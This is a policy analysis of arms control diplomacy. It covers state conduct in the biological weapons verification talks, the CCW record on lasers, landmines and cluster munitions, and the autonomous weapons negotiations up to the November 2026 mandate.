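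None of this means the United States was stalling. From July 2001 it openly opposed the protocol and tried to close the forum. A state that wanted to stall would have praised Tóth's text, asked for another year to study it and kept the group meeting. Critics could fairly accuse the Bush administration of wrecking the negotiation, and of discourtesy in December, but it was open about its aims.

Russia's case is harder to judge. It has proposed many alternatives, and its demand for binding verification is also China's stated position. But as long as the United States resists binding measures, Russia can call for inspections with little risk of having to accept them.

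Russia's conduct elsewhere counts against it. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits to biological sites after Yeltsin's admission. The arrangement broke down before foreign experts had seen the main Russian military laboratories. Vorontsov's statement calls for states to report more on their military biological work abroad, which would mainly affect the United States. A government that wanted effective verification would also offer to open its own laboratories.

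Russia has weakened its case most by blocking talks. In 2023 and 2024 it objected to how observers would take part in the annual meetings, which kept members from adopting rules of procedure and so from discussing anything of substance. The special conference would have left the verification talks free to continue. Guthrie describes Iran's position as substantive but says Russia seemed to be using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance, and this distinction seems right.

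Still, Russia joined the working group in 2022, has accepted most of the draft, at least provisionally, and has not rejected the proposed group on verification. Its delegates may distrust any promise to deal with verification later, because other governments have avoided the subject since 2001. A state that feared this would insist on a single package, as Russia did in December 2024. But such a state would probably have said so before the second-last evening.

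Soviet history strengthens the suspicion but does not prove it. The government that ran Biopreparat had an obvious reason to fear inspectors. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. If the accusation is true, Russia has the same reason to fear them. But a state with something to hide might prefer a weak protocol, which would make it look compliant, to no protocol at all.

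Iran looks most like a state that wants different terms. It has long complained that sanctions and export controls deny it equipment and materials for peaceful biology, although the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of both. This complaint fits Iran's wider interests, since sanctions have hurt its economy for decades. Iran also showed some flexibility in August 2026, when it asked for more time on a paragraph about exchanging information, then accepted a revised version the same afternoon.

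But even a sincere demand can block an agreement if other states find it unacceptable. Exporting states will not give up the right to refuse a sale that could help someone make weapons, and Iran knows this after decades of the same argument. It is uncertain whether Iran would settle for less, because the other states have offered it little beyond wording.

Most delegations in these talks have blocked something. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund for assistance, although South Africa said its budget rules made voluntary payments difficult. China would not accept a verb weaker than "acknowledge" in a sentence about biosecurity guidelines drafted in Tianjin. The United States had supported endorsing the same guidelines in 2022 but by August 2026 wanted to delete the reference to them. India asked for verification that treats all states equally. It also helped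 lead the small group on sanctions, the hardest subject, and produced compromise text within days, which is useful evidence that it was not stalling.

### What would settle the question

Records of the policy review that preceded Mahley's speech could do most to settle the American case. They may show that officials looked for changes that would make the draft acceptable and found none, or that senior officials had decided against a binding protocol before the review began. Under a presidential order, most classified American records of historical value from 2001 are due for automatic declassification on 31 December 2026, although agencies can exempt sensitive ones.

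The instructions that Moscow sent to its delegation in Geneva in December 2024 would help show whether Russia was stalling. A delegation seeking better terms normally has a fallback position, the least its government will accept. Instructions that contained objections but no fallback would be strong evidence of stalling. Moscow is unlikely to make the instructions public soon.

Observers could tell earlier from Russia's conduct. Russia could offer one of its military laboratories for a practice visit, a far greater concession than another speech in favour of verification. It could also let the working group adopt its report on 11 December, since the package includes the verification talks Russia has demanded. If Russia blocks the report over a point it never raised in four years of meetings, the charitable reading of December 2024 will be much harder to believe.

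Other governments could also improve the evidence by asking Russia and Iran, before the final day, for the exact wording on which each would join a consensus, and then accepting as much of it as they can. A state that wants better terms would have a reason to answer and to keep its word. If it made a new demand each time, the others would have evidence that it was stalling, and they could still withdraw the few concessions they had made.

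## Is the forum or its members the cause of delay? Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The biological weapons talks have always run by consensus, so it is hard to say how much of their delay comes from the rule and how much from the governments that use it. Some other weapons talks have moved to forums where no state has a veto. If the consensus rule caused the delay, such a move should produce an agreement among roughly the same states, whereas if the members' interests caused it, the move should only produce a treaty without the objectors.

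The CCW's early record is close to an experiment on whether the forum or its members cause delay. Between 1995 and 2011 its members took up five subjects under the same consensus rule. They banned blinding lasers, agreed on how to clear up unexploded munitions, adopted weak limits on landmines, and failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines or cluster munitions. The rule alone cannot explain such different results. On landmines and cluster munitions, the willing states wrote their own treaties outside the CCW.

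### Blinding lasers

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that governments declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Most delegations paid little attention because they thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for a ban. Governments that opposed any rules argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. From 1989 to 1991, the ICRC held four meetings of experts on what lasers do to the eye and how blindness compares with other war wounds.

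The CCW's members called their 1995 review conference to deal with landmines. Sweden had to press hard for wording that left room for other protocols, and the preparatory group didn't hold a session on new protocols until its third meeting. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair. Its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the device's main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Officials who had thought the weapon was a distant prospect now took it seriously. In July, 51 members of the US Congress asked the Pentagon to support a ban, and on 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry agreed to negotiate one.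 Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

The conference set aside only four half-days for the negotiation and adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if the lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. According to Stop Killer Robots (2014), many of the major military powers found the protocol acceptable because it banned only anti-personnel lasers.

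The talks in Vienna may well have kept the Pentagon from buying its rifle laser. It cancelled the laser during the conference and explained that it wanted to take a lead in stopping the weapon's spread. So the United States may have done more than agree to what it had already decided to do, even though the central definition follows Perry's announcement closely.

### Landmines

The landmine talks broke down at the same conference, under the same rule. Delegates needed two more sessions before adopting an amended protocol on 3 May 1996. It banned anti-personnel mines that metal detectors could not find, and required mines outside fenced and guarded areas to destroy themselves or stop working after a set time. Armies could still lay mines, and had up to nine years to meet some of the new requirements.

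That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States attended and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. In the CCW it could have held up the whole text until it got these changes.

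According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

Leaving the CCW therefore gave the willing states a much stricter treaty within fourteen months of Axworthy's invitation, but did not bring in the most powerful objectors. This partly supports both explanations of delay. The consensus rule had stopped more than a hundred governments from adopting a ban they were ready to accept, and a few powerful states still kept their mines outside the ban because of their own interests.

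### The protocol of 2003

After Ottawa, the CCW's members still made law on a related subject. In December 2001 they told a group of experts to discuss explosive remnants of war, the munitions that lie unexploded or abandoned after the fighting ends. A year later they gave the group a mandate to negotiate. The members adopted the group's text as the CCW's fifth protocol on 28 November 2003, and it entered into force in November 2006 (UN Geneva, 2006).

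A discussion mandate had led to a binding protocol in less than two years. The protocol requires whoever controls the territory to clear the remnants, and it requires armies to record what they fired and share that information. It does not restrict any weapon, and it softens many of its duties with phrases such as "where feasible". The United States, Russia, China and India have joined it.

The CCW last made new law 23 years ago, with this protocol, so the claim that it has made none in 30 years is wrong. But the members have not restricted any weapon since they amended the landmine rules in May 1996.

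The same group also worked on anti-vehicle mines in this period. The United States and Denmark had proposed rules for them, but Russia and others resisted. According to a United Nations record of the 2006 review conference, the Austrian delegate Petritsch regretted that "five years of intensive work" had not led to a protocol. Many of the same diplomats negotiated on both subjects, in the same forum and under the same decision rule. An army loses little by promising to clean up after a war, but several large armies rely on anti-vehicle mines to defend their borders. This comparison is the best evidence in the CCW's record that members' interests matter more than the forum.

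### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these explosives fail to go off and can kill people years later. The large-scale use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 gave campaigners an opportunity to push for new rules. That November, six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Support grew to 27 states during the conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2006).

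The United States, with British support, prevented the mandate, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW* by the campaign group Article 36. The members adopted a weaker British proposal instead. Mexico's delegate called it inadequate but did not want to block consensus "as done by some delegations", Reaching Critical Will reported. Norway then announced it would start its own talks.

In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo agreed to work towards a treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that Norway added a line to the declaration encouraging states to keep working in other bodies, and that Germany was drafting a text for the CCW. On 30 May 2008, about eighteen months after the failure in Geneva, the participants in the Oslo process adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons.

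Forum exit also changed the politics inside the CCW, because the prospect of a treaty elsewhere made it harder to refuse talks. The United States reversed its position in 2007 and called for a negotiating mandate in the CCW, which Article 36 interprets as a reaction to Oslo. The Acronym Institute doubts that the CCW would have agreed on even a limited mandate without Norway's initiative.

In 2011 the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel backed a draft protocol that would have required states to destroy all cluster munitions made before 1980. The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord* reports that the draft would have allowed newer ones if no more than 1 per cent failed to explode, or if they had a single safety mechanism. On 25 November, more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties said that there was no consensus, and the protocol was not adopted. This time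 many of the objectors supported a complete ban and used the consensus rule to stop a weaker text that the largest military powers were ready to accept.

They had reason to fear that a new protocol permitting modern cluster munitions might make those weapons respectable again. But they also gave up a chance to have more of them destroyed. Suppose, using invented figures, that members of the ban own 20 of the world's 100 cluster munitions and everyone else owns 80. A protocol that got rid of 30 per cent of the 80 would destroy 24 weapons, compared with 20 under the ban. If the owners felt free to buy 24 new ones, however, the protocol would achieve no reduction and would weaken the stigma.

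At least some of the ban's supporters objected to the terms of a second treaty rather than to having one. The Oireachtas (2012), Ireland's parliament, recorded the government's view that a protocol binding states outside the ban would have been useful if it had been compatible with the ban. After states leave a forum and agree on a stricter standard, they may find it harder to accept a compromise in the original forum.

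### Governments that changed sides

Britain helped to block negotiations in 2006, and Human Rights Watch (2006) also listed Australia among the governments that rejected them. Both countries signed the ban in December 2008. They could rely on the United States to prevent a treaty in the CCW, but they could not prevent one in the Oslo process and had to decide whether to join.

This is the strongest evidence that the forum itself mattered, but both countries had also changed leaders in 2007. The Oslo negotiators also made concessions to governments like these. They allowed members to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, and exempted some advanced weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions. States still bargained over military interests after the talks moved, but no single state could now block the result.

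### What the exit treaties did to outsiders

People who favour exit often argue that a treaty can restrain states that never join it, by making the weapon shameful. The treaties have clearly coincided with large changes among their members. Ninety-four members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 179 million submunitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008. All three sources come from the campaigns for these treaties, though they also publish much that is unfavourable to their cause.

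The record outside the treaties is more mixed:

| Conduct of non-members | Landmines, mid-2024 to October 2025 | Cluster munitions, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 12 states make mines or keep the option; 4 appear active | 18 states make them or keep the option; evidence of new production in 9 |
| Transfer | The United States sent mines to Ukraine; Iran advertised some for export | Evidence emerged of North Korean supplies to Russia |
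| Use | Russia and Myanmar extensively; reports of use by Iran and North Korea | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine |

The political scientist Adam Bower argues that the landmine treaty created a new social standard that changed the behaviour even of major powers outside it, including the United States. American conduct gives this argument some support. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that after the treaty the United States used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. It also transferred none until 2024.

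But the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty. The treaty may have helped to keep it in place, but cannot have caused it. Gleditsch and colleagues (2018) raise the same problem for states that joined the treaty. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of their study, governments that had not used landmines were more likely to sign, and the same history may explain why they complied. If so, signing did not itself change what states did, which is close to the argument that governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

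Restraint outside the treaties has weakened during the war in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and announced two shipments of landmines in late 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would let American forces use landmines anywhere in the world. That month the United States also voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against the resolution, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 outside the treaty.

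Some members have left as well. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025. According to SIPRI, no state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty before. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries condemned the decision. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine has declared the landmine treaty suspended during the war, although the other members say its terms do not allow this.

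The Stimson Center, an American think tank, blames the US landmine shipments for the treaty's deterioration. The shipments may have made it easier to leave, but the five countries that left all border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, so the Russian threat does not fully explain the withdrawals. Still, they suggest a ban is most fragile where governments think they may soon need the weapon.

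### What the successes had in common

Low military value, early timing, a champion state and a credible threat to leave are the usual explanations for why some talks in the CCW succeeded. The five cases do not support them equally:

| Subject | Military cost of the rules | Timing | Main champions | Threat to leave the CCW | CCW result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Before wide use | Sweden | None | Ban, 1995 |
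| Anti-personnel mines | Significant | After decades of use | France, then Canada | Only late in the talks | Weak limits, 1996 |
| Explosive remnants | Low | Long after the harm began | Netherlands | No open threat | Protocol, 2003 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | High | After decades of use | United States and Denmark | None | None |
| Cluster munitions | High | After decades of use | Six states, then Norway | Carried out from 2006 | None |

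The only factor that separated the two clear successes from the other three cases was that militaries had to give up little. Early timing helped with lasers, because few armies had bought the weapon and few companies made it, but the other success, on explosive remnants, dealt with an old problem. Every subject had a champion, so having one was not enough, though without Sweden lasers would probably not have been on the agenda.

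A threat to leave the CCW played no visible part in the laser talks. On cluster munitions, it led to a negotiating mandate but no protocol. An implicit threat may have helped in the talks on explosive remnants, since the delegates all remembered the Ottawa process and the major powers had reason to show that the CCW could still produce agreements.

Five cases are too few to prove much, and the argument would be circular if the only evidence that a weapon matters to a government were its refusal to give it up. What a government stands to lose from a ban can also change, and in the case of blinding lasers the forum helped to change what one of its members wanted. The Pentagon treated the lasers as worth keeping until the summer of 1995. Then negotiators narrowed the ban, Congress objected to the weapon and the date of the conference forced a decision.

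### What would settle the question

The clearest test of whether the forum causes delay would change only the decision rule and keep the same text and states. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, came close to this. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The three objectors have stayed out, as have Russia and India, which abstained. China also abstained, but it joined in 2020. The consensus rule had therefore been stopping the treaty, though changing it did not persuade most of the governments with doubts to join. Some governments have proposed moving the autonomous weapons talks to the General Assembly, which would repeat the test on a harder subject.

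British records could help to explain why governments change their positions. Cabinet papers from 2006 to 2008 should reach the National Archives by the end of 2028, except any that departments withhold as sensitive. They may show that ministers meant to keep their cluster munitions until the Oslo process made them choose between signing a ban and staying out of it. In that case, the CCW had let Britain put off a decision it was able to make. If the new prime minister, Gordon Brown, had already wanted to give the weapons up, Britain might have accepted a ban in Geneva too, but the United States could still have blocked it.

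## Does long discussion narrow disagreement? Autonomous weapons since 2014

The CCW's members agreed quickly on blinding lasers and explosive remnants, where the rules required little of their armies. Autonomous weapons are harder because several large armies want them. Defenders of the CCW argue that patience is useful on hard subjects, since governments that keep talking come to understand one another's worries and find wording they can all accept. The talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 in one forum under one decision rule, so their mandates and drafts can be used to test this argument.

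If discussion narrows disagreement, the members should agree on more of the substance in 2026 than they did when the talks began, and some governments that opposed new rules should have moved towards accepting them.

### The mandates from 2013 to 2026

| Decided | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions the weapons raise | Informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | Explore options and, if possible, recommend some | The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) from 2017, and 11 guiding principles in 2019 |
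| 2019 | Clarify and develop aspects of a framework | No agreed proposals for the 2021 review conference |
| 2021 | Elaborate possible measures | Modest reports in 2022 and 2023 |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | An agreed set of elements in September 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Report due in 2028 |

The informal meetings lasted four or five days each. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers argued over what autonomy is and whether armies would ever build such weapons, without having to reach any agreement. The GGE was due to start in August 2017, but the UN cancelled that session because too many members had not paid their dues.

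The group drafted ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. Under the principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and governments should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. Few governments had disputed these points.

At the December 2021 review conference, many members wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. When the group met that March, Russia blocked its agenda and delegates had to continue informally.

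The tasks in the table become steadily more concrete, and no renewal clearly reversed earlier work, which is some evidence of progress. However, none of the six mandates settled whether the result would be binding, the question on which governments disagree most. Progress was also slow partly because the group seldom met. Its formal sessions from 2014 to 2026 total just over a hundred days, or about five months of ordinary work.

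### What the group agreed in September 2026

The 2023 mandate finally gave delegates a text to work on. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a draft. He revised it after each round of comments, so delegates called it the rolling text. Over three years, the group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings and more in informal ones. On the last day, 4 September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) still reported doubts that the members would agree, but they adopted a final report that day.

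Governments described and criticised its contents the following week at a meeting to prepare the review conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows broad agreement among them about what had survived and what had not:

| Subject | Agreed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | A working characterisation | |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, to ensure that armies comply with the law | A human's authorisation for major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
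| Performance | Users can understand a weapon's use and likely effects; steps to reduce risks and bias | Weapons must be reliable, predictable and traceable |
| Prohibitions | Those that follow from existing law | Bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people |
| Oversight | Humans stay accountable | Fresh legal reviews after a weapon is modified; ethical considerations |

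A characterisation describes what distinguishes the weapons, and is looser than a legal definition. The 2025 draft had described them, roughly, as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening. The American delegate said that agreement on this had "long eluded us". Agreement may still be incomplete. The chair read out an interpretation of the wording on the last day, and Colombia and Ireland want it to accompany the text, which suggests that some states read the characterisation differently.

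The phrase "control and human judgment" joins two rival terms. Campaigners and many governments had wanted "human control", while American military policy uses the term "human judgment".

Drafters usually put square brackets around words that some governments don't accept. A report that needs consensus can't keep any brackets, so in the last week delegates had to agree on each disputed passage or drop it, and they dropped many. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, names the United States and Russia as the countries that pushed to weaken the text. Norway's milder explanation was that some of the measures had not matured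 in time.

Governments can reach consensus by deleting the paragraphs they dispute, without any of them changing its mind, so an agreed text does not by itself show that disagreement has narrowed. Some of the elements seem to repeat what governments had already accepted. The statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, which the Red Cross delegate welcomed in September, was already among the guiding principles of 2019. The same delegate regretted that the report mostly recalls general rules and gives little operational guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons.

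### Which governments moved

Better evidence comes from governments that accepted something they had earlier refused. Israel denied in 2024 that existing law requires human control, yet in September 2026 it joined the consensus on control and human judgment. Spain's delegate recalled that only some delegations had at first wanted the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. He said acceptance grew until it included every delegation. Cuba disagreed, saying the final text no longer reflected the approach.

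Governments gave up little by making these concessions, since the elements bind nobody and the group recommended them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". But a government that intended to concede nothing could have refused to make them.

Governments with intermediate positions have moved furthest. In 2017 France and Germany proposed that states begin with a political declaration. By September 2026 France was willing to accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument, or something less if others could not agree. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to one that combined binding and non-binding parts.

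Russia's position has hardly changed. It had objected, among other things, that states could not discuss restrictions before they shared basic terminology. The group then agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons, which at least partly met that objection. Days later, the Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting that his country's position was unchanged and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. In Russia's defence, the characterisation was loose, and Russia had asked for a definition.

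The United States moved both toward agreement and away from it. Its delegates helped write the passages on the human role and praised the result. But after voting for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, it voted against the October 2026 resolution. An election had changed the administration in between, and this seems to have shifted the American vote more than a decade of meetings did.

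### Counting the supporters

Campaigners and diplomats quote several figures for the support behind a treaty, and these measure different things. Sources can even describe the same figure differently. Stop Killer Robots uses the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

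| Number of states | Date | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, plus the CCW's African members | September 2026 | Called for negotiations on an instrument, using the group's text | Joint statements, in the United Nations transcript |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one | Stop Killer Robots |
| 130 | October 2026 | Signalled support for a new treaty | Campaigners' database, cited by Løvold |
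| 163 | October 2026 | Voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations | UN vote, reported by Løvold |

The 47 states and the African group were the most specific, saying they were ready to start from a particular text. Ireland's delegate counted them together as a majority of the CCW's members, but they did not insist that the instrument be binding. The 130 include states outside the CCW, which have no say in its decisions. The 163 supported negotiations on "an instrument", and some may want only a voluntary one.

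The groups overlap, so adding their numbers together would count some governments more than once. Many governments have not committed themselves, so the 30 that remain after subtracting the 98 from the CCW's 128 members are not necessarily opponents.

Support for a treaty has clearly grown since 2014, when campaigners could name only five states that called for a ban. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, on a resolution that asked the CCW to negotiate. Nearly the same number of governments thus supported a much more demanding request.

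The small group of opponents changed. India voted no in 2023 but not in 2026, when the five countries voting no were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Three years of talks and resolutions had persuaded some doubters, but the United States, the world's largest military power, had joined the opposition.

### Three plans for the next mandate

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its members had three main plans to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed taking two years. The United States wanted a longer process leading to voluntary rules.

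| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | Five-year mandate, first version by the end of 2029 | More sessions each year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument, legal force undecided | 2028 | 20 |

The adopted plan has fewer meeting days than the plan for a treaty in one year. It keeps the ten days a year that the group had from 2024 to 2026, even though governments that disagreed about almost everything else had wanted more meeting time. The American delegate had told the preparatory meeting that writing an instrument would need more sessions and more detailed work.

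### The dispute over observers

The members had to adopt an agenda before they could discuss any plan, and Russia blocked it. The trouble had started the week before, on 12 and 13 November, when the annual meetings of two existing CCW protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants, both ended without an agenda (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

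Russia was complaining about the European Union, which has attended the CCW as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and in a "non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. The rules would also have applied to the Red Cross and campaign groups.

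Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The British delegate objected that putting observers last suggested they had nothing useful to say. The United States and Panama also criticised the conditions.

The same dispute disrupted the review conference on its opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The members never adopted an agenda, so they could not fully review the convention and its protocols. They spent most of the week on the autonomous weapons mandate instead, largely in closed meetings.

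The EU did use a forum on weapons law to attack Russia's conduct in a war, so Russia had a real grievance. But Russia could have replied without disrupting anyone else's work. Instead it held up the agenda, which made discussion of every other subject depend on settling this dispute. It had used the same kind of objection in the biological weapons meetings of 2023 and 2024. The dispute does not show that Russia and the United States coordinated their obstruction, because the United States opposed Russia on this point.

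### The last two days

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan, while about a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were all in square brackets. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", which would have returned the group to its 2023 task. Others wanted "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". A new sentence about the purpose suggested that the text would mainly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

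On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, and the wording then changed several times overnight:

- a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that meant in a treaty that is already a framework for protocols;
- a protocol;
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which members would presume to be a protocol;
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements;
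- an instrument to "negotiate", including prohibitions and restrictions;
- an instrument to "elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

The governments that wanted a treaty made most of these concessions. They had already given up the promise of binding force when Russia raised its final objection, which was to the word "negotiate" and to prohibitions and restrictions. Refusing might have ended the talks, because the group's mandate had run out. Panama had said in September that it doubted the value of another mandate without negotiations, and that five days a year would be enough for one. Most of its allies evidently preferred a weak mandate to none.

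Under the decision adopted on 21 November, the group will meet for ten days in 2027, starting in March, and for ten more in 2028. It has to agree on the text by consensus, and the CCW's members will then decide the text's legal form, also by consensus.

### Two readings of the result

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. In a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the ministry emphasised that governments had agreed to begin drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).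 Max Tegmark, who chairs an organisation that campaigns against the weapons, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

Optimists give most weight to the change in what the group is allowed to write. In 2014 governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. They now have a shared description of one, an outline of the human role and permission to draft an instrument. The mandate does not exclude a binding protocol. The members reached this point during a war in Europe, when relations between the major powers were at their worst in decades.

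Pessimists argue that agreement shrinks each time the group comes close to a decision. The rolling text grew more detailed for two years, while delegations could comment on it without committing themselves, then shrank in the week when they had to adopt it. Schialer's plan also shrank within five days. Pessimists conclude that the earlier agreement was never real, because the objectors had no reason to spend effort opposing a draft they could cut at the end. The objectors can make cuts again in 2028, first when the group adopts its text and then when the members decide on its form.

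Both sides are partly right. Discussion has narrowed disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon and what human control involves, and it has brought hesitant governments closer to supporting a treaty. It has not narrowed the disagreement over binding rules between the majority and the two strongest objectors, the United States and Russia. Officials can learn from one another what a term means, but these two governments already understood what a treaty would do and did not want it.

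The pessimists still have to explain why the objectors accepted any text in September. Either could have blocked it, as members had blocked substantive conclusions in 2021. Perhaps they wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where they have a veto, and needed to give the majority a reason to stay. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive". If that was their motive, the quality of the discussion had little to do with their concession.

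### What each reading predicts

| | If discussion is narrowing disagreement | If it is only extending the talks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Members adopt the agenda quickly and start on draft articles | The dispute over observers, or a new one, takes up much of the session |
| Rest of 2027 | Objectors propose wording of their own on reliability and on reviews after modification | Objectors ask for more study and reopen what the group agreed in 2026 |
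| Legal form | Delegates discuss it openly before the final session | Delegates leave it to the last night |
| End of 2028 | A protocol, or an instrument with some binding parts | A voluntary text, or another mandate |

Reviews of modified weapons would make a good early test, because in September the United States named them as an issue on which the group simply needed more time, and the group now has that time. If the Americans help to write a clear rule in 2027, their explanation was honest, but it will look more like an excuse if they again object to one without offering an alternative.

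The share of the text that has been agreed would be a poor test of whether disagreement has narrowed, because in the last round observers could learn very little from it about what would survive. If a government accepted even a small duty beyond existing law, that would be better evidence.

The US presidential election in November 2028 could bring in a government more willing to accept a treaty, but too late for that year's meeting of the CCW's members. They usually meet in November, when the outgoing administration will still be in office. Unless American policy changes sooner, a voluntary text or an extension into 2029 seems more likely than a protocol. An extension could still be sensible if the incoming administration had said it was willing to negotiate.

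### Moving to the General Assembly

Tegmark urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". A week earlier Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had called for a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Governments could run such a process themselves, as Canada and Norway did for those treaties, or ask the UN General Assembly to convene it.

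States could also force the issue inside the CCW, as Panama mentioned in September. Under Article 8, a majority of the members, provided it includes at least 18 states, can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. This would get around a veto on starting negotiations, but the CCW's practice of consensus would presumably apply to the conference too, so a single state could still stop it from adopting anything.

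The General Assembly can avoid that problem because it votes. It could adopt a resolution that set the dates for a conference, gave it the task of negotiating a binding treaty and allowed it to settle disputes by a two-thirds majority. The more than sixty states outside the CCW would take part as equals. They had a chance to speak on the subject in May 2025, when the Assembly held two days of informal consultations in New York.

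The Assembly used this method for nuclear weapons. In December 2016 it voted to convene a conference on a treaty to ban them, and the conference adopted one on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, after about four weeks of negotiation. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons took part, and none has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be negotiated just as quickly and also fail to include the countries that have the weapons.

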